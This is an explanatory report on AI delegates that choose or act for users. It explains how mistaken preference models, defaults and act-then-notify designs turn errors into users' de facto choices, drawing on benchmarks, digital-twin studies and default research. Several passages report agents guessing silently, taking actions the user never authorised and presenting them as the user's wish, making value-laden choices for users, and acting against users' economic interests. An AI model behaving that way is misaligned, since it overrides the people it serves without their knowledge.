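# How an AI delegate's mistakes about its user become the user's choices

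## What an AI delegate does, and how a wrong guess can become a choice

An AI delegate is a system that chooses or acts for one person, and its choices depend on a stored or inferred picture of that person's tastes, priorities and limits. This picture is the delegate's preference model, which could be a few sentences of plain text, a set of numerical scores or a summary of old purchases. People have long relied on human delegates, such as travel agents, secretaries and spouses who do the shopping. These delegates also act on guesses about what somebody else wants, and some of them guess badly.

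By late 2026, AI delegates were an ordinary consumer product. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* describes many consumers turning to Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots for tasks ranging from researching products to buying them. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, a dot works in the background on its own cloud computer, and OpenAI's plugins let it reach over 4,000 apps. Some of the decisions people hand over are important. *Et Tu, Brute?*, a 2026 study of whether such agents serve their users' economic interests, mentions travel bookings, insurance and the choice of an educational programme.

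### What goes into the preference model

In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of agents built on large language models, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write a delegate's behaviour as a policy, π(a | s, h, p), which is the probability that the agent takes action a given the state of the outside world s, the agent's own working notes h, and the user's preferences p. In practice the agent has only an estimate of p, written p̂, which it computes from data about the user. It favours the action that looks best by that estimate, but how well the action suits the user depends on the real p. After each action, the agent updates its estimate using the outcome and the user's reaction, and Xu and colleagues expect these updates to align the agent progressively more closely with the user. That expectation is reasonable as long as the user's reactions reveal the agent's mistakes.

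The data include explicit preferences, which the user has stated outright ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences, which the system infers from behaviour. Explicit statements are very informative, but people make few of them, as Xu and colleagues note, so designers rely on inference. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes this shift in ChatGPT's memory. The 2024 version saved a fact mostly when it had a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. From 2025 a background process went through past conversations and wrote its own summary, and the 2026 version relies on that process far more heavily. A passing remark can now enter the record without anyone asking for it, though the user can open a summary page and correct it. A new dot starts from this same memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

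Google's equivalent, Personal Intelligence, draws on email, photographs, past restaurant reservations, searches and YouTube history when the user connects those services. Past behaviour is often good evidence of what a user wants. In the experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about three-quarters of subjects conveyed their preferences to an AI at least as well through their choices as through a written statement. But subjects were poor judges of which method worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56% handed the decision to the more accurate of the two resulting agents, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

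Behaviour can also mislead an AI delegate about what its user likes. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a parent with hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course. The system may conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent is there out of love for a son who plays. A standing error like this stays in the preference model and affects many later decisions, from birthday presents to holiday plans. Woodward suggests telling the assistant "I don't like golf", which works if the user has noticed the mistake.

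Sometimes the record doesn't settle a question, and the delegate has to ask or fill the gap. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps for a user, distinguishes two bad ways of filling it. In a "silent default", the agent never considers the question and accepts whatever value the app has pre-filled. In a "silent guess", it recognises that the question is open but answers it from history or plausibility, without asking. Together with faulty or missed inferences from the user's history, these errors occurred in 89% of the failed runs of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and 84% of those of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. These figures don't measure how often the agents failed, but they suggest that when an agent of this type fails, it has usually navigated the app well enough but misjudged the user. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that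 leading models systematically fail to tell when a user's stated preferences settle a question and when they leave it open. A delegate built on such a model may take an action the user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted.

### What comes out, and what silence does

A delegate can return a ranked list, pre-select a single option, or complete an action. The agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) read a user's profile and inbox, query a database and return a ranking, so the user still has to choose from the list. If the delegate pre-selects an option, the user only has to accept or reject it, and if it has already acted, the user can only object afterward.

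Much therefore depends on whether the user is involved before or after the delegate acts. In propose-then-confirm, the delegate selects an option and nothing happens until the user approves. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the launch page for an earlier agent that worked through a web browser, says Operator should ask for approval before it submits an order or sends an email. In act-then-notify, the delegate carries out its choice and tells the user afterwards. Current products mix the two. A dot can suggest the next step or complete it, and the user chooses what it may do on its own. One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* combines both modes. The dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less and checks the shop's price-match policy unasked, but it starts the refund request only "once you approve".

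The modes differ most sharply in what happens if the user does nothing. Under propose-then-confirm, nothing is bought, while under act-then-notify, the purchase stands. In that case, the delegate's pick has become the default, the option that takes effect without any action by the user. The result is a de facto choice, an outcome that holds because nobody changed it, whether or not the user would have picked it. Confirmation is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. A user who taps "approve" under a single flight has agreed to that flight without seeing the ones that the preference model ruled out or being asked about the belief that led to their exclusion.

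People seem to want to make the final decision even when doing so leaves them worse off. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 participants play a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with privately assigned values and tried to gain by trading. Everyone played three games, in random order, each with a different form of optional help from the same language model. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself and showed its reasons, but the player could not veto it. When asked which they would use again, 44.0% of the players chose the Advisor, 19.3% the Delegate and 15.2% the Coach, while 21.4% wanted none of them.

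Yet the Delegate was the only form of help that showed any sign of a gain for the group. Groups with access to it captured 0.084 more of the largest total gain possible in their game than human-only groups from an earlier experiment, which had captured 0.537. The evidence is weak, because the p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after Zhu and colleagues correct for making three comparisons. Their explanation is that people filter the machine's good offers. Of those who asked the Advisor for an offer, 29.4% changed it before submitting, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the model took about ten seconds of a sixty-second turn to respond, which left less time to review its advice.

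The game's most important feature for this report is that the experimenters assigned the values, so nobody had to infer what a red chip was worth to a player. The experiment shows what a capable delegate may achieve when there are no personal tastes to get wrong, and in that case human edits mostly lose money. When the delegate's model of the user's preferences is wrong, editing is how the user would catch the mistake. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise, a "veto window" in which the delegate shows its intended action and its reasons, then goes ahead unless the user objects in time. This gives the user a chance to review the action, but silence still counts as approval.

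### Ana and the long layover

Suppose Ana flies several times a year and has a delegate book her flights. Its preference model contains the line "always wants the cheapest fare". Perhaps she once asked for something cheap, or the line comes from bookings she made as a student. In fact, Ana would pay up to 60 dollars more to avoid a long layover.

Her own ranking of flights follows the sum

fare + 60 × L,

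where L is 1 if the trip includes a long layover and 0 if it does not, and the lowest total wins. The delegate ranks by fare alone. Say that one flight costs 240 dollars with a five-hour layover and another costs 275 dollars without one. The delegate picks the first. By Ana's reckoning that flight costs her 300 dollars, against 275 for the other, so the booking leaves her 25 dollars worse off while appearing to save her 35.

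More generally, let d be the extra fare for avoiding the layover. If d is above 60 dollars, Ana and her delegate both choose the cheap flight, and the wrong line does no harm. If the convenient flight is also cheaper, they both choose that one. The delegate chooses against her only when d is between 0 and 60, at a cost to her of 60 − d. The error can therefore remain in the model through many bookings that Ana would have made herself, and checking any one of those would not reveal it.

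The example assumes an airline that allows such agents, and some no longer do. In November 2026 United (2026) announced restrictions on unauthorised third-party AI assistants, giving "unintended purchases" as one of its reasons, though it also has its own app to promote. An unintended purchase in United's sense is likely to surprise the customer, whereas Ana's problem is that nothing surprises her.

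The wrong line becomes Ana's choice gradually. The delegate books the 240-dollar flight and sends her a notice. The booking is now the default, and people tend to leave defaults alone. Ana does not open the itinerary, because the last dozen were fine. The delegate treats her silence as agreement and as another confirmation of the line about cheap fares. The next two trips go the same way. A year later, Ana has a favourite café at the connecting airport, and when a friend asks about the five-hour stops, she says she doesn't really mind them.

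At that point the standing error has become an entrenched error, one that persists because the processes meant to correct it no longer do. The sequence is not inevitable. Ana might read the notice, the software might give no weight to her silence, or she might never stop hating layovers. A booking and an unread notice are enough to cause one layover. The delegate's false confirmation and Ana's growing tolerance keep the layovers coming, because they weaken the delegate's evidence about Ana and her own sense that something is wrong, the two sources from which a correction could come.

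### Slips, sellers and changes of mind

Some bad bookings are one-off slips that don't come from the preference model, such as when the delegate books 12 May after Ana asked for 12 June. The slip may do more harm than any layover, but the next booking will probably be right, so Ana needs only an override, which replaces the delegate's choice in a single case. A standing error needs a correction, which changes the preference model itself. If Ana swaps one flight but leaves the line about cheap fares in place, the delegate will pick the same kind of flight next time.

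Ana's five hours in the lounge come from a mistake in her delegate's record of her, not from anyone's bad intent. No one planned them, and no one especially profits from them. Manipulation by a seller is different. An airline might word its listings to steer AI agents toward a more expensive ticket, and this could mislead even a delegate with a perfect picture of Ana. A delegate can also work against its user. *Et Tu, Brute?* shows agents becoming misaligned even though their prompts instructed them to act in the user's best interest. But Ana's delegate may be following both its instructions and its record of her exactly.

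A real change of mind is harder to tell apart from an adaptive preference, a liking that forms in response to what a person is given. Suppose Ana takes a lower-paid job and, having thought about it, would now rather have the 35 dollars than the five hours. The line in the preference model has become true, and a delegate that keeps booking layovers serves her well. From outside, she looks much like the Ana with the favourite café, because both take the cheap flight and say they are content. But this Ana weighed her money against her time, while the other may have come to like what she was given.

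Changes of mind also cause lasting errors, since a model of the user that was right last year can be wrong now. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's paper on its system, warns that the assistant might propose an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. Few users would let that mistake pass, but an outdated assumption about their view of layovers is much easier to miss.

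### What a good delegate is worth

When the preference model is right, the case for delegation is strong. A delegate can compare more flights than Ana has patience for, and can keep tracking a price after she has stopped thinking about it. Hardly anyone checks a television's price three weeks after buying it, so most people would never have claimed the 300-dollar refund in OpenAI's example. Without a delegate, people often choose in a hurry or don't choose at all. And if the delegate has correctly predicted what its user wants, asking for confirmation takes up the user's attention without improving the choice.

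A delegate with a standing error can still be worth keeping. If Ana would need an hour to find and book a flight herself, and she values that hour at more than 25 dollars, then the delegate leaves her better off on the trip above, even with the layover. She has good reason to be satisfied, but her satisfaction helps hide the error, because she is comparing the delegate with doing the job herself. To see the mistake, she would have to compare it with the same delegate with one line of its preference model changed, which would save her both the hour and the 25 dollars. Nothing in her ordinary use of the delegate shows her that alternative.

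## How preference models go wrong and stay wrong

The preference model may contain a line such as "always wants the cheapest fare" because the user put it there. Ellis and Huang open *Should I State or Should I Show?* with a traveller, much like Ana, who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight and may get an extremely long layover because the traveller never told the agent to avoid one.

### What people say and what they choose

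To find out how well people can describe their preferences to an AI, Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and their bonus could depend on what the agent picked. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 either the 13 choices or the instructions, and compared its picks in 13 new pairs with the person's own. It matched 74% of the person's picks when given the choices and 71% when given the instructions. An agent with no information about the person matched 65%.

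The gap between choices and prompts is small, but it seems to come from how people write the prompts. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, the match rate rose to 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the choices. So the preferences could be put into words, but people had trouble doing it. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's. Prompts worked worst for people whose choices often broke the standard economic theory of risk, perhaps because their preferences take longer to describe. Participants also picked the better agent no more often than chance, apparently because they misjudged which was better, since 82% had picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other.

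A delegate that has both kinds of evidence must also decide which to follow when they conflict. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Given both the prompt and the choices, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of those cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Two delegates could therefore treat the same user differently given the same evidence.

A delegate can easily infer too much from a choice. A traveller who turns down an 80-dollar hotel upgrade has shown that the upgrade is worth less than 80 dollars to them. If the delegate records "doesn't care about upgrades", it has gone beyond the evidence, because the traveller might still pay 50. Further refusals at 80 dollars or more fit both readings, so the delegate can collect a long, consistent history without learning which is right. How much it learns depends on which choices it sees. In the lottery experiment, two choices between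 closely matched lotteries worked as well as a written prompt, while two choices where one lottery was plainly better brought the match rate only to 68%.

Inferring more from the same record doesn't seem to help either. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a language model turn 100 people's survey answers into profiles, under rules that ranged from "use only what the person stated" to "infer aggressively". More aggressive inference did not improve predictions of the same people's other answers by a statistically significant amount. Organising the record under fixed headings improved prediction by 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points over the raw transcript, and most of that gain came from the section on preferences and priorities.

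### What a high average hides

The profiles in that study were for "digital twins", language models that use a record of one real person's answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. Market researchers build them to replace surveys. A twin is close to a preference model without a delegate, since it predicts what someone would say but doesn't act on the prediction.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test, at Columbia University. They built twins from people's answers to over 500 questions, then put 19 new studies to 1,784 of those people and to their twins. For each answer they computed

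accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / width of the scale,

so a twin that answers 6 where the person answers 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.833. They also calculated a correlation across people, which is high when the twins of people who gave higher answers gave higher answers too.

| What the prediction used | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
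| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model was 75% accurate with personal information and 73% accurate without it. A model can score well without any information about an individual if most people give similar answers. Suppose ten diners rate spicy food from 1 to 7, and nine answer 6 and one answers 2. A model that predicts 6 for everyone scores 1 on nine of the diners and 0.333 on the tenth, for an average of 0.933. A delegate that relied on it would order the tenth diner the wrong meal every time.

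Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, work out how much of a twin's score is of this kind. They split a person's answer to a question into four parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular taste + noise.

A general tendency leads someone to give higher or lower answers than other people on all questions. A particular taste is a remaining difference that repeats when the person answers again, such as liking jazz more than most people do but disliking cilantro. Particular tastes were separated from noise using a dataset in which about 2,000 people had answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. Of the variation around the average answers, 6.4% came from general tendencies, 54.8% from particular tastes and 38.8% from noise. The twins captured about a tenth of the particular tastes. People's own earlier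 answers to the same questions, which the twins were not given, captured 58%.

In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, a rule that predicted the average answer for everybody scored higher than the twins, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where models with low average error mostly stayed close to what people in general would answer. This makes a delegate less useful, because a user can already find the average choice without one, for example from a bestseller list.

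Other results are more favourable. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. In their best set-ups, the twins reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59, about three times the Columbia correlation. They tested the twins on held-back questions from the same survey that supplied the records, whereas the Columbia team wrote new studies. This may explain much of the difference, because a record of somebody's tastes helps most when the new question resembles the old ones. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins did far better on questions about support for policies than on the rest.

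Collecting more detail about a person does not always make a model of them more accurate. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared digital twins built from fixed interview questions with twins built from interviews in which an AI asked follow-up questions. Both predicted people's answers better than twins built from demographics alone, but the follow-up questions brought no further improvement. Errors arose when a question was far from anything covered in the interview, and when the twin reasoned through a question that the person had answered on a quick reaction. Adding the person's response to one similar task did improve the predictions. A delegate with years of grocery orders may therefore predict its user's grocery choices well and still have little relevant evidence when it chooses their first insurance policy.

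Better models may close some of this gap. Ahn and colleagues found no improvement with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, but both are older than the strongest models of late 2026. An ordinary statistical model that could also learn from other people's answers to each question extracted two to three times as much from the same records, so the records contain more about individuals than the twins extracted. In the German survey, models were more accurate when given the raw history of a person's answers than when given a written summary of it, so assistants whose memory consists of written summaries may predict their users less accurately than they could.

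### How a remark becomes a trait

When an assistant writes its own memory of a user, a remark can also affect answers beyond the conversation it came from. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with RememberedAs, a benchmark of 100 everyday decisions in areas such as health, money, law and safety. For each decision, the question stays the same and only the assistant's memory of the user changes. Two AI judges then check whether the answer contains the critical items, which are pieces of information that would change the decision or protect the user.

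In one version, the user asks for help with a task such as a dinner menu or a parking form, and mentions being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms. The assistant then writes notes for future use. Four of the five models recorded the remark in at least 99% of runs, and the fifth, Claude Haiku 5.5, in 78%. GPT-6 Luna wrote, "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", and added that it should use gentle language. The note applies to every later question, including ones about medicine or a tenancy.

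Later answers missed a critical item more often, by 3 to 14 percentage points depending on the model, but some of that increase came from having any earlier conversation. When Cahyono compared the results with the same conversation without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 8 points. The evidence that a remark turns into a trait is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the trait makes later answers worse.

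A preference the user has stated does more damage. With neutral memory, between 4% and 16% of answers missed a critical item. Adding the line "prefers short, simple answers" raised this to between 12% and 64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 16% to 64%, while GPT-6 Luna, the least affected, went from 4% to 12%. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The user did ask for short answers, but probably without considering questions about hazards such as carbon monoxide.

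Across all the models, answers written with a cue about the user in memory missed a critical item 14 points more often than answers written without one, mostly because they were shorter. When the answers were equally long, the difference was only 3 points. A short answer can still include a warning. In one question, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator out of the rain. With the line about short answers in memory, Gemini recommended a covered spot at least 20 feet from the house, garage and windows, in 23 words.

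The stored style preference also made most of the models more likely to make decisions that ought to belong to the user. Twenty of the scenarios depend on the user's own priorities, such as the choice between term and whole life insurance. With neutral memory, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off (0–3% of answers). With "prefers short, simple answers" in memory, Gemini did so in 38% of answers, DeepSeek in 33%, Haiku in 15%, GLM-5.3 Flash in 10% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. Asked whether to fly or take the train to Edinburgh with two young children, Gemini began its answer, "Take the train."

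Cahyono tried two remedies on a harder case, in which the assistant's memory described the user as anxious and fond of brevity, and the user also asked it to keep things simple. One remedy told the assistant never to leave out important information, and to say so in one line if details were missing. The share of answers that omitted something without saying so fell to between 2% and 8%, but much of the content was still left out. Gemini omitted a critical item in 58% of its answers, down from 68%.

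The other remedy has two stages. The model first lists one to three points the user must know, using the question and the relevant facts but not the user profile. It then writes the simplified answer, which must include those points. This cut Gemini's rate of incomplete answers from 68% to 44% and DeepSeek's from 47% to 19%, and it beat the instruction for every model except Haiku, where the two did equally well. It also cut the share of value-laden choices that DeepSeek made for the user from 60% to 15%. It requires one extra call to the model. The order of the steps probably explains the gain, since the profile can affect the wording but not the list of essentials.

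These results are limited because all five models were inexpensive, an AI wrote the scenarios, and the only human reviewer, Cahyono, is not an expert in the subjects covered. The omissions also did not clearly lead to worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, the share of harmful or uninformed plans stayed between 20% and 23% in every condition, presumably because the model could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, which many human users could not do. Preferences can also enter memory from text the user did not write, such as a web page the assistant summarises.

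### When a true preference goes out of date

The repeated survey answers in *Item-Mean Surrogates* suggest that an entry about a user may deserve doubt within weeks, even if it was accurate when the assistant wrote it. When people answered the same questions again after four weeks, nearly two-fifths of the variation in how they differed from the average did not repeat. Much of that may be momentary noise, which the data can't separate from real changes of mind. Either way, a single answer is a weak basis for a permanent entry, especially one with no date or source to help the delegate judge its age.

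An obvious remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tried this with agents that carry out set tasks, including purchases on a simulated shopping site. Their agent used past results to decide how to use its memory, and multiplied each result's weight by γ for each step of age. With γ = 0.998, a result 100 steps old keeps 82% of its weight, and the agent completed 54.0% of the shopping tasks. It completed 48.7% when old results kept their full weight, and no more than that when the weights fell faster.

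This was one model with an uneven pattern, and preferences are a harder problem than task results. A delegate that gives less weight to older information will discount an outdated taste in hotels, but also a peanut allergy that the user mentioned once, three years ago. It would need to know which preferences tend to change, and it can't work that out from their age alone.

### How errors reproduce

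So far each error has come from outside the delegate, such as from a vague instruction or a casual remark. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent's own behaviour can bring an error back, which they call error reproduction. The agent stores a faulty rule, acts on it, and saves a record of its actions to memory. When it later summarises its records, it may infer the same rule from the actions that rule produced.

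Deleting a mistaken rule leaves in place the records it shaped and any rules already derived from them. If a delegate has booked Ana onto cheap flights for a year because of a rule that she prefers them, it can infer the same rule again from those bookings after the rule is deleted.

Wang and colleagues break one round of this process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records being summarised include some that the agent produced with a faulty rule in view. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then faulty, and η the chance that the agent goes on to store it. The chance that all three happen is

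q × α × η.

For example, if q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.9, the agent stores a faulty rule in this way in 18% of rounds. A designer can reduce this rate to zero by leaving affected records out of the summary, which makes q zero, or by rejecting every faulty rule before storage, which makes η zero but requires the designer to be able to recognise a faulty rule. The formula doesn't imply that errors grow from round to round, or that the old rule caused the new one.

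Their solution is to keep the records but not the rules. The agent works out guidance for each task, uses it once and discards it. In tests of two models on two sets of tasks, discarding the guidance always beat storing it, by between 3.3 points (Qwen3-Coder-Next on household tasks in a text game) and 28 points (Llama-4-Scout on the same tasks). Errors can still return through the records, but no faulty rule stays in memory to be reused.

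The evidence that bad rules produce more bad rules is weaker. In most of six settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But a rule counted as suspect if tasks that used it failed more often, which could mean that the agent used it on harder tasks. The group sizes are also missing. Stored rules can also help. In another test, of 30 tasks, the agent succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones, which is about five more tasks with correct rules and one fewer with incorrect ones.

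None of these agents had to model a user's tastes. A delegate does, which probably makes its position worse. An agent that fails to buy the specified product has a failure on its record, but when a delegate books a layover the user didn't want, the record looks like a success unless the user objects.

### Remembering a preference and acting on it

A preference model can also be correct without affecting an AI's recommendations. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The chatbot stores the allergy correctly, but when the user asks for a Thai dish in a later session, it recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

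To measure how often this happens, they planted 1,000 preferences in the chat histories of 50 invented users and tested 16 memory systems on each preference twice. A "Know" test asked about it directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). An "Act" test set a task where it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. The utilisation rate is the share of remembered preferences that the system also acted on:

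utilisation rate = passed both tests / passed the Know test.

Even the best system, built on Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two-thirds of what it remembered. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it read the whole chat history, and 54.6% when a memory tool called Mem0 first extracted the facts. Rates were lowest for health preferences, followed by preferences about therapy and emotions, which the systems nonetheless recalled best. Linking a pollen allergy to a picnic takes one more step of reasoning than matching a favourite cuisine to a restaurant.

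This looks like the opposite of what happened in RememberedAs, where the models applied "prefers short, simple answers" too widely. The difference may be that a style preference applies to every answer, while an allergy matters only in some situations, which the model has to recognise. A delegate could therefore apply a casual remark about length too widely and still overlook a medical condition at dinner.

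Feng and colleagues also traced the causes of 722 cases in which the Mem0 system passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original conversation containing the preference. This fixed 31% of the cases, in which the system had failed to retrieve the preference. Stating the preference in a plain sentence fixed another 53%, in which the model had been unable to extract it from the conversation. In the remaining 16%, the model was given the plain sentence and still didn't act on it. A user who opened the memory page in one of those cases would find the allergy listed correctly and have nothing to fix.

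## Why pre-selected options stick

A mistake in the preference model does little harm if the user rejects the option it leads to. Ana's delegate wrongly believes that she always wants the cheapest fare, but she could still swap each flight with a layover for a better one. Whether she does depends on how much better the other flight is and how much trouble it is to switch.

### The override rule

In its simplest form, a user replaces a default only if

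gain from the better option > cost of noticing + cost of searching + cost of acting.

The override cost is the sum of these three costs. For Ana, noticing means opening the itinerary and spotting the five-hour stop. Searching means finding a flight she likes better, and acting means making the change and paying any fee.

Suppose two flights both cost 240 dollars, but one has a long layover. A delegate that ranks by fare alone can't tell them apart, so it picks the one with the layover because that flight is listed first. Ana would pay 60 dollars to avoid the layover, so the mistake costs her that much. If the delegate asks before booking, she switches, because it takes only a few minutes, which she values at 10 dollars. If the delegate has already bought the ticket, a change fee brings the total cost of switching to 150 dollars. Ana then keeps the layover, and she is right to, because switching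 would cost 90 dollars more than avoiding the layover is worth to her.

So every error that costs less than overriding it goes uncorrected. If overriding costs 150 dollars, Ana accepts every layover the wrong line causes, since none costs her more than 60. If it costs 10 dollars, she fixes most of them. As before, let d be the extra fare for avoiding the layover, so that a wrong booking costs her 60 − d. If d is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60, she overrides five wrong bookings in six, and the rest cost her 5 dollars each on average. Including her effort, a wrong booking then costs her about 9 dollars on average, compared with 30 if she could never override.

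Small errors can still add up, because the rule applies to one decision at a time. If the override cost is 30 dollars and a layover costs Ana 25, she will sensibly keep the booking. Over twelve such trips she loses 300 dollars without having a reason to override any of the bookings. Correcting the preference model at the start would have been worth up to 300 dollars of effort, but she can't see that from any one itinerary.

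Ana also has to guess what she would gain from searching before she does it. If the delegate shows her only the flight it picked, she doesn't know whether a direct one costs 240 dollars or 400. A user who expects little from searching won't search, so some errors go uncorrected even when fixing them would be worth more than the effort of overriding them.

### Effort, recommendation and reference point

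A default often affects how much the user likes each option, though the override rule assumes it doesn't. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) draws on earlier work by Dinner and colleagues to describe three ways a default influences a choice. Keeping the default takes less effort (ease), keeping it can look like following a recommendation (endorsement), and people judge the other options by comparison with it (endowment).

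Pre-selected options stick partly because changing them takes effort. The override rule already covers this reason, and designers can raise or lower the effort. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, then began to require a notarised statement. Act-then-notify raises the effort in a similar way. Ana can reject a flight with a tap before the delegate buys it, but afterwards she may have to cancel it, pay a fee and find another, perhaps at a higher price than on the day the delegate booked.

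When people take a default as a recommendation, its effect depends on who seems to be recommending it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. The default on a pension form is the same for every employee, so someone with unusual circumstances has an obvious reason to ignore it. A label such as "chosen for you" removes that reason because it implies that the delegate has already considered those circumstances. If the preference model is wrong, the user gives the recommendation more weight than it deserves.

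The reference point matters because people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In the earlier example, Ana's options are a 240-dollar flight with a layover and a 275-dollar nonstop flight. If she sees both before either is booked, she takes the nonstop, because it costs 35 dollars more and she would pay 60 to avoid a layover. If the delegate books the cheaper flight before she sees the alternative, that booking becomes her reference point, and the extra 35 dollars feels like a loss. If losses count double for her, it weighs as much as 70 dollars, so she keeps the layover even when there is no fee to change flights.

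### Evidence from pensions and forms

The best-known evidence that defaults stick comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its 401(k) retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Earlier recruits had needed to sign up. Fifteen months after the change, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new employees and 11 points higher overall, as summarised in a later chapter by Choi, Laibson and colleagues.

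A substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled participants also kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination few earlier recruits had picked. The defaults thus became de facto choices on a large scale. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia (the effort route) and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice (the recommendation route).

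Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-out default with an opt-in one. They measured the effect as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Defaults increased uptake by d = 0.68, and in the studies with a yes-or-no outcome they changed the choices of about 27 people in every hundred. The results varied widely, and sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 cases, no clear effect in ten and a clear negative effect in two. The average is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a particular default will hold, although effects were larger for consumer purchases, where many delegates work.

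To find out why the results varied, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design used each route. Effects were larger where the default looked more like a recommendation or like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against the override rule, because the studies hardly varied the effort of opting out, and none required anything like Chile's notarised statement. The ratings are also a rough substitute for asking participants what they thought, and the status-quo result weakened under a different statistical method.

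In four experiments and a pooled analysis that added four pilots, White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide. With longer decision times, the advantage was trivial or absent. People usually use a delegate to save time, so many will glance at its pick for only a few seconds, which is when defaults seem to work best. The same result suggests that a user who takes time to compare flights may not be influenced by the default at all.

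### How large is the effect really?

Defaults are one kind of nudge. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) quotes Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. A pre-selected flight with a free "approve" button fits that definition. A finished booking with a 150-dollar change fee is more than a nudge because the fee gives the user a financial reason to keep it, so studies of nudges may understate how likely users are to do so.

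Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled 447 results from 212 publications and reported an average effect of d = 0.43, along with moderate publication bias. This bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't, which inflates the average.

Two replies in the same journal argued that Mertens and colleagues should have corrected their headline figure for publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several correction methods and got an average of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other methods and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

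Neither reply shows that defaults fail. Maier and colleagues separately analysed nudges that change the structure of a choice, a category that includes defaults. The average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the data were about equally consistent with a real effect and with none. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23, with weak evidence that the effect is real. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their scepticism, but they rely on the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so this isn't independent support.

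Jachimowicz and colleagues had also checked for publication bias. The results suggested that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, and adding estimates for those studies raised the average effect to 0.80. Szaszi and colleagues applied the same method to nudges of all kinds and got one of their near-zero figures. Research on defaults may therefore be less biased than research on nudges in general, although such checks can mislead when results vary this much.

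A later re-analysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), disputes the near-zero averages. Of the published results, 91% are positive, and most of those are small. The correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so they imply that many negative results went unpublished to balance the positive ones. It may instead be that few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot. The published results alone can't show which explanation is right.

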